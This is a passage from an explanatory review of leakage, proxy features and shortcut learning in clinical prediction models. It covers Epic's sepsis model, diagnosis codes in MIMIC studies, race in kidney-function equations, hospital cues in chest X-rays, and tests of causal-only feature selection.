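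The researchers split the data by date of admission and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in the training data. Three standard types of model reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that had many more inputs from the same records. The models scored this well because they used codes that reveal the outcome, and predicting death from a code for brain death is of no use to a doctor. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98.

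To see how often other researchers make this mistake, they then collected the 100 most-cited studies that had built prediction models from MIMIC data. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

The study does not show how much the codes inflated the results of those 37 papers, because Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the models without the codes. The effect probably varies a lot, since a diabetes code usually reflects something doctors knew on the first day, while a cardiac arrest code often describes how the stay ended. A model trained only on codes from earlier admissions would have shown how much of the 0.97 came from hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital data, which few outsiders can inspect,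 are at least as bad, but have no evidence for that.

### Antibiotic orders in the Epic sepsis model

Diagnosis codes fail the audit simply because they arrive too late for the live model to use. An antibiotic order is harder to judge because the system receives it immediately, so the model can use it.

If a sepsis alert sounds whenever a doctor orders antibiotics, and 80 of 100 patients with sepsis have an order at some point, the alert appears to catch 80% of cases. For 60 of those 80 patients, the doctor ordered antibiotics after recognising sepsis, so the alert adds no information. For the other 20, the doctor ordered them for a different reason, such as a bladder infection, so the alert could draw attention to sepsis the doctor had not recognised. The sensitivity for early warning is therefore 20%. The 60 patients stay in the denominator as misses because the alert did not sound while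 their sepsis was still unnoticed.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had such an input, medication orders. An Epic director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company had studied hundreds of variables for their predictive value and chosen 50, including these orders.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63 using only scores from before the onset of sepsis, well below the developer's figures. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

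Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how sepsis, the prediction target, was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. If treatment helps define the target and is also an input, some of the measured accuracy is circular.

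In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

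| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, an alert gave almost no information about a patient, because 5% is also the share of all patients who had sepsis. The fall from 79% to 20% is close to the one in the invented example by coincidence.

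Antibiotic orders account for only part of the fall, because earlier predictions also have less data to draw on. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Between the second and third cut-offs, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. On that comparison, more than half of the loss in Epic's model would have happened without any leaking input.

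The scoring method may also have pushed the figure below 0.5. It used the highest score from each stay, so a patient who spent four days in hospital without sepsis had more chances of a high score than one whose scores were counted for only a few hours after arrival. The finding that the model gave little early warning at this hospital still holds, because even the simple model without orders did slightly better.

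Epic defends its sepsis model by pointing to patient outcomes. In 2021 it cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better results for patients. In 2024 a spokesperson said that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and reported benefits, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. These benefits could be real even if Kamran and colleagues are right. An alert that comes after a doctor orders a blood culture but before the patient receives antibiotics may still speed up treatment. For that purpose the culture order is a legitimate input, because the model makes its prediction after the order. The evidence on outcomes is mixed, though. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but it identified patients by billing codes, and an alert may lead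 doctors to record milder cases as sepsis. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released the new version in 2022, adopting Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites company documents that describe less reliance on antibiotic orders. The new version still takes medication administration as an input. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, and more than 100 were still using the original.

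In the largest evaluation so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They repeated the test with an earlier cut-off, at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
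| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alerts that were right, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUC barely fell at the earlier cut-off. When the model flagged a case before clinicians did, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is a large improvement on the original, which did worse at all four sites. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the inputs, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the training data at the same time.

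Two features of the study may make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers' version of Sepsis-3 counts only patients who eventually received a culture and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom everybody missed is not counted as an error. The alerts were also live, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helps create the label used to score it. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this second effect and found that the rate of recorded sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely.

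In a silent test, the model runs on current patients and stores its predictions without showing them to anyone on the wards, which avoids the problem of live alerts. The test also checks timing, because a live feed cannot contain a result that has not arrived. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model this way for 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and did not fall when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics.

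That result is less reassuring than it looks. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so a cut-off at those orders removes very little. Their alternative definition, SEP-1, is a better test because it dates onset from abnormal vital signs and organ dysfunction. The AUC fell slightly under that definition.

With a cut-off at the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, although the paper's discussion reports no significant decline under any definition. The drop may be due to leakage, or to the analysis keeping mainly patients who had a lactate order, who are sicker and more alike and therefore harder to rank. The second explanation fits the paper's reported increase, from 0.24 to 0.38, in a measure of precision that rises when cases are more common.

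Dutta and colleagues expect future versions to use doctors' and nurses' notes, from which a language model could extract information such as a suspicion of infection. Such a note fails the audit for the same reason an antibiotic order does, which is that its author already suspects an infection. The note is also harder to screen out, because the suspicion can appear anywhere in the text.

### Inputs that are costly or rarely collected

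Some inputs that pass the audit are still missing for many patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the revised model's scores in the first hour after arrival if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The practical loss is probably smaller, since many people who are septic within an hour of arrival are obviously ill. The same model would be more useful at a hospital that runs blood counts faster.

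The problem is common outside sepsis. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that predict lung complications around surgery. It found that hospitals inconsistently record some key predictors, such as lung function tests and estimated blood loss, and that this limits a model's use at another hospital.

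When an input is available for only some patients, designers can leave it out, use it where it exists, or ask the hospital to collect it from everyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a certain blood test for 300 patients, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis.

| Choice | Sepsis cases caught | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the test out | 30 of 50 | 0 |
| Use it where it exists | 32 of 40 tested, 3 of 10 untested | 0 |
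| Test everyone | 40 of 50 | 700 |

Using the test result where one exists catches five more cases in total, but it makes the model worse for untested patients, among whom it would otherwise have caught about six in ten cases. Testing everyone catches another five, with 140 more tests for each additional case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the test's price and risk, so the answer would differ between a finger-prick and a CT scan. The estimate for testing everyone is also optimistic because it assumes that the test works as well in patients whom no doctor thought to test. A developer with results only for the other 300 patients has no data to check this.

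## Finding inputs that stand in for something else

An input that is available on time and does not leak the answer can still predict the target for a reason that will not last. A *proxy feature* is an input that predicts the target because it is associated with something nobody measured. For example, admission from a nursing home can predict sepsis because it stands in for frailty and late referral, not because it causes sepsis. A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the target in the training data for reasons unrelated to the intended task, such as snow in the background of bear photographs. Models learn both because training favours any pattern that reduces errors on past cases.

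Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe how this happens when developers combine data from several sources. Some parts of an input, written X′ here, do not depend on the target but do give away the source, Z. A model can use them in two steps, first inferring the source and then applying the outcome rate at that source:

P(Y | X′) = Σ P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X′), summed over the sources z

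Suppose a model looks for mentions of drug misuse in notes from two clinics. In the training data, 30% of clinic A's notes and 5% of clinic B's mention it. Clinic A's rate is higher because researchers picked notes that did. If a certain abbreviation makes it 90% likely that a note came from clinic A, a model using only that abbreviation would predict a 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5% chance that the note mentions drug misuse. Clinic A then starts sending all its notes instead of a selection, and its rate falls to 5%. The abbreviation still identifies the clinic as well as before, but the prediction is now more than five times the actual rate.

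For each input, a reviewer can therefore ask why it predicts the target, and who or what could change that.

| Input | Why it predicts sepsis | Who or what could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Defences against infection weaken | Very little in the short run |
| Latest lactate | Levels often rise in severe sepsis | A new analyser or unit of measurement |
| Admitted from a nursing home | Residents are frail and may arrive late | The homes' managers |
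| Whether anyone ordered a lactate test | A doctor was worried | A protocol that orders the test for everyone |

Physiology changes slowly, but a nursing home can change its referral policy in an afternoon without telling whoever runs the model.

### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, but asthma was a proxy for intensive care. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

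Some invented figures show why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if untreated and 5% die with intensive care. Nearly all the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, so the model predicts a risk of 5% for them, below the 10% average for all pneumonia patients. If the hospital admits only patients with a predicted risk above 8%, it sends the asthma patients home, where their risk is 20%. Of every 1,000 sent home, 200 die, compared with 50 if they had received intensive care. Testing on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care, so the 5% prediction is correct for them.

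In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under the usual care. He says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project also had neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team judged them too risky to use on patients. It could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it had no way to find out what else they had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, may also receive aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

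Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.9% of whom died. It sums a risk curve for each of 46 inputs and a term for each of ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma effect appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients too receive earlier or more aggressive care. None of the 46 inputs records intensive care, so the model cannot separate the effect of a disease from the effect of its treatment.

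The researchers suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, setting it to zero brings the prediction to roughly 10%, which is high enough to get the patients admitted but only half their risk at home. The correct figure of 20% would have to come from an expert or other data, because the records contain almost no untreated asthma patients. Retraining without the asthma column is less predictable, because the new model could recover part of the effect from related inputs such as wheezing.

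### Race in kidney-function equations

Laboratories estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), how fast the kidneys filter blood, from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. A widely used 2009 equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. Race stood in for whatever causes this difference, because the cause itself was not an input to the equation.

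Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier ignores the diversity of the people it covers. Some institutions stopped applying it. In 2021 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, the research group that develops the equations, compared dropping the multiplier with refitting the equation to the original data without race. It tested all the versions on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 other studies that had measured kidney filtration rate directly. The errors below are medians in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. The last column shows the estimates for a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dl, calculated from the published coefficients.

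| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Gap between groups | Estimate for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race multiplier kept | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 62 |
| Race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 54 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 58 |

An estimate below 60 counts as a sign of chronic kidney disease, and the man in the example falls below 60 under both equations that leave out race. An estimate that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a drug dose, and one that is too high can delay treatment.

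Deleting the multiplier without refitting the other coefficients changes the estimates only for Black patients. Refitting adjusts those coefficients to a compromise between the groups, which spreads the error over both but does not narrow the gap between them. The researchers also varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which shifted the error in each group but did not change the gap. All three equations put at least 85% of their estimates within 30% of the measured value in both groups, so an overall accuracy figure would hardly have distinguished them.

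Adding a measurement of cystatin C, a protein that also indicates how well the kidneys filter, helped more than either change. Equations that used both markers and left out race were more accurate than the race-free creatinine equations, and their errors differed less between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, pooled tests of two-marker equations, some with race and some without, and found an average bias of 1.8 units in both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is much less certain, with a 95% interval about 8.7 units wide.

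A US task force recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine equation, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Few laboratories routinely measured cystatin C at the time. The task force considered the availability of tests and the consequences for care, as well as accuracy.

### The timing of laboratory tests

The pneumonia model also used a proxy that its designers had not listed as an input. The patient records stored a zero when nobody had measured blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function. The model learned to associate a zero with lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well.

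Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the strength of such signals for 272 laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random from a single year. They predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended, using age, sex and race plus either the result or its timing. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same kind, the time since that test.

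For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test ordered had a different chance of survival from those who didn't, whatever the result. Their chance was usually lower, but higher for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests done at routine check-ups. Of patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

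Timing predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). That figure comes from patients with two tests of the same kind, and it depends heavily on the interval between them. When patients had only one test, the best single predictor was the result, or a flag marking it as high or low, for 51% of tests, and the hour or the day for 48%. The models were deliberately simple and had no information on diagnoses or drugs, so timing would probably add less to a fuller model.

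A hospital manager could change what a 4 am blood test indicates about a patient's risk without any change in patients' health. Suppose that 100 patients have blood drawn at 4 am because a doctor is worried, and 15 of them die within three years. The hospital then starts to test every inpatient at 4 am, which adds 300 patients, 15 of whom die within three years. The death rate after a 4 am test falls from 15% to 7.5%, but a model trained on the old records still predicts 15%, twice the true rate.

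Deleting the timestamps would not remove all of this information. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a separate model fills in missing results before the main model uses the records. The developers acknowledge that the main model can still partly access the pattern of testing, and they ran control analyses to measure how much that pattern contributes.

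Agniel and colleagues argue for modelling the processes behind these signals explicitly, rather than discarding the signals, and for updating the model as practice changes. A 4 am order reflects a doctor's judgement, which may not appear anywhere else in the record.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

A proxy in an image may be a pattern of pixels that nobody has noticed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and on others from Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this difference arose because the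 researchers counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

With such different rates, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861 without any information about the patients' lungs. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined test images but only 0.815 in Indiana. The combined score was inflated because recognising the hospital helps to rank patients from different hospitals, though not patients from the same one. Within Mount Sinai the same network scored 0.805, and within NIH 0.733. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as it had at the hospitals it was trained on.

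To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates also worsens a model's predictions elsewhere, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
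| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the balanced set did worst at the familiar hospitals and best in Indiana. A developer who chose among the five models by their ordinary test scores would have picked the one that did worst at the new site. The size of the loss is uncertain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap, but all four models trained on unbalanced sets did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

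Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers created a more extreme version of this problem by taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with positive X-rays from a collection of published figures and web images and negative ones from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated the sick from the healthy perfectly. The models did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region. Those models also did well on their own data but poorly elsewhere.

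### Tests for site and nuisance cues

A nuisance is a property of the data that should not affect the answer, such as the sharpness of an image. Four tests can help show whether a model could use one or already does.

One way to check whether inputs reveal where the data came from is to train a second model to predict the site from them. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but cropping it out would not have been enough, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed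 only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one set of images had inverted colours.

High accuracy in this test shows that a shortcut is available, but the disease model may not use it. In the balanced training set, the hospitals were just as recognisable, but recognising them did not help predict pneumonia. The test also requires a record of the site or department, and it cannot detect cues that look the same everywhere.

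A second test is to train a model on the suspected nuisance alone. If the model predicts the target better than chance, the data contain a shortcut. For tabular data, a developer can replace each laboratory result with a yes or no for whether the result exists. For images, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one nuisance. The networks showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

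A clean result covers only the nuisances that someone tested. One of the three clean collections, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, and models trained on that dataset did poorly elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues took the negative images from another collection, so combining the two sources may have introduced a shortcut that neither contained. A nuisance can also carry some medical information, so a positive result is not always a fault. For example, hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move.

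Testing at a new site comes closest to the conditions of use, but it misses shortcuts that work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, and popular datasets often contain images taken after this treatment (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*). Suppose that 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in an archive have a drain, and that a model finds 95% of those but only 40% of the others. It finds 84 of the 100, and will do about as well on another hospital's archive with a similar share of drains. In an emergency department, where patients do not have a drain yet, it finds only 40%. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from new hospitals' X-rays, so part of a COVID-19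 model's accuracy there could still come from shortcuts.

Performance can also drop at a new site when the model does not rely on the source, for example because the new site defines the disease differently. Tan and colleagues offer a more controlled version of the test for models that classify text. Their software draws test sets from the existing sources and varies how much more common the outcome is at one source than at another. In the X-ray data, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A developer could test the same model on sets where pneumonia is 28 times as common at Mount Sinai, equally common at both, and 28 times as common at NIH. If performance within those sets falls sharply as the ratio reverses, the model depends on the source. This test does not require data from a new hospital, but it works only for sources that the developer has recorded. Tan and colleagues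 also compared 19 training methods and found that removing the link between source and outcome from the training data remained a strong option.

The fourth test, editing the suspected cue, gives the most direct evidence about what a trained model uses. DeGrave and colleagues first identified cues the model might be using with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. They then swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the predicted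 odds about 700-fold.

The control is needed because an edit can make an image look unnatural, and a model may react to that rather than the cue. Those figures come from individual images, so they show that the model responds to the markers but not how much of its overall accuracy depends on them. Editing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut that is spread over the whole image, as the hospital's identity was in Zech and colleagues' data.

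### Shortcut detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on medical images tries to make these checks less laborious and less dependent on a lucky guess. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, which screens a collection before training and selects a subset of images for people to inspect. AutoQC's developers warn that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, so screening images for visible faults can cover only some of them.

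A hospital that prompts a large, general-purpose commercial model to read X-rays usually cannot inspect its training data, and can only test how it behaves. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that ranks the visual concepts behind such a model's answers. When the researchers asked a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These are signs that a doctor thought the patient was ill, much like a blood test at 4 am. Nobody has to suspect wires in advance, but the method can only rank concepts on its list.

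People cannot see some of the cues that networks use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that networks can pick up subtle traces of attributes such as sex, age and race in several kinds of medical image, and proposes a way to locate a shortcut within the image. A developer cannot cut out and swap such a trace the way DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, but can still check whether a network is able to predict the attribute, and whether the diagnostic model gets worse on test sets in which the attribute is no longer correlated with the disease. Both checks require a record of the attribute for each patient, which many image collections lack.

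## Deciding whether to keep non-causal inputs

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes a strict rule for deciding whether a model may keep an input that is a proxy. The paper reviews the software part of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, and drafts new requirements where the existing ones do not suit machine learning. Under one of these, MLFS1, developers would have to show that every feature is "causally related to the output of the ML component". In the paper's example, a pedestrian detector could not use the average pixel value of the image, even if that value correlated strongly with pedestrians in the data.

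ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can check software against a complete specification. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train the model on examples, and it can then pass a test for the wrong reason. MLFS1 is meant to remove some of these wrong reasons in advance. A companion requirement, MLTE1, is to analyze why tests passed or failed.

MLFS1 does not specify the direction of the causal relation. A pedestrian causes a pattern of pixels, so a rule that admitted only causes of the target would exclude camera images. It would also exclude lactate from a sepsis model, since severe sepsis raises lactate. If the rule also admits effects, it excludes less than it seems to. A pedestrian in a dark coat slightly lowers the average pixel value, so even that rejected feature would be allowed on a literal reading.

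Salay and Czarnecki suggest using LIME to check compliance. LIME estimates how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, and an expert then judges whether the important features were relevant. LIME can reveal that a model relies on average brightness, but the expert alone judges whether that feature is causal.

Most of the research tests a narrower rule, which is to use only causal features, meaning inputs that influence the target.

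### Why causes should be stable

Let C stand for all the direct causes of the target Y. The theory behind the narrower rule assumes that the probability of Y given C is the same in any two environments e and e′:

P_e(Y | C) = P_e′(Y | C)

The probability of Y given C stays the same when the values of C or anything else developers measure change, as long as the process that produces Y does not. If a certain infection in a patient with weak defences leads to sepsis one time in five, that remains true when a hospital admits more such patients. The chance of sepsis after an antibiotic order can still change, because it depends on when doctors choose to order antibiotics.

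A guarantee about the worst case follows. Let f be any prediction rule, free to use all the inputs, and let P range over every distribution that a shift could produce without changing how Y arises. The rule that predicts the average of Y given C minimises

sup_P E_P[(Y − f)²]

which is the largest expected squared error over all those distributions. If a model puts weight on a non-causal input, some shift can move that input far enough to make the error as large as one likes. Moving the causes does no such damage, because the model's predictions correctly follow them.

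The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The inputs must include every direct cause of Y, no unmeasured factor may influence both the inputs and Y, and the shift must not change the process that generates Y. The guarantee also does not cover mild shifts, under which a model with non-causal inputs can be much more accurate.

In practice, some causes are almost always missing. If U stands for the unmeasured causes and C_s for the measured ones, the relationship that a model can learn is

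P_e(Y | C_s) = ∫ P(Y | C_s, U) · P_e(U | C_s) dU

The first factor inside the integral is stable, but the second can differ between environments. Suppose 20% of 80-year-old patients who take immune-suppressing drugs develop sepsis, compared with 5% of those who do not. The model has data on age but not on drugs. At a general hospital where 10% of these patients take the drugs, the risk at age 80 is 6.5%. At a transplant centre where 50% do, it is 12.5%. Age is a cause of sepsis at both hospitals, yet a model trained at the general hospital would predict about half the true risk for 80-year-olds at the transplant centre.

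The process that produces the target can also differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Nastl and Hardt (2024) cite this case in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and point out that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal.

### A test on 16 tasks

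Nastl and Hardt tested the narrower rule on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from the TableShift benchmark of Gardner and colleagues. They sorted each task's inputs into groups by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes.

| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
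|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal inputs, plus those with effects in both directions or a plausible but uncertain effect | The four above, obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

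Of the 25 inputs for diabetes, 4 were causal, 17 arguably causal and 6 anti-causal. The researchers trained many types of model on each set of inputs, tuned them on data from the training environments, and tested them in those environments and in one they had held out. The main comparison used 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, models with every available input had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set beat the causal set in the same way. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new environment with all inputs than with the causal set. The causal set had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where its model predicted the more common outcome for everybody.

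Models given only anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant guess inside the training environments, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly outside them. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones still improved accuracy outside the training environments in all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tried training methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, that are designed to find stable relationships. Across eight tasks, none did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

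*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on some of the same tasks, with less tuning. Its averages, which are percentages of correct predictions outside the training environments, show roughly how large the differences are.

| Training method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
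| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The last three methods aim at robustness across groups or environments. XGBoost, the most accurate method, gained 6.8 percentage points when it went from causal to arguably causal inputs, and only 0.3 more when the rest were added. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all inputs than with the arguably causal ones. The evidence against using only the few inputs known to be causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for keeping inputs that nobody can connect to the target.

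Some of the causal lists were very short. In the task of predicting hospital deaths, only five of the 7,491 inputs counted as causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A model given only these inputs lacks nearly everything that determines whether an intensive-care patient survives. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the majority outcome for everyone. These results show what happens when developers apply the rule to the data they have, but they do not test the theory, which applies only when the inputs include all the causes.

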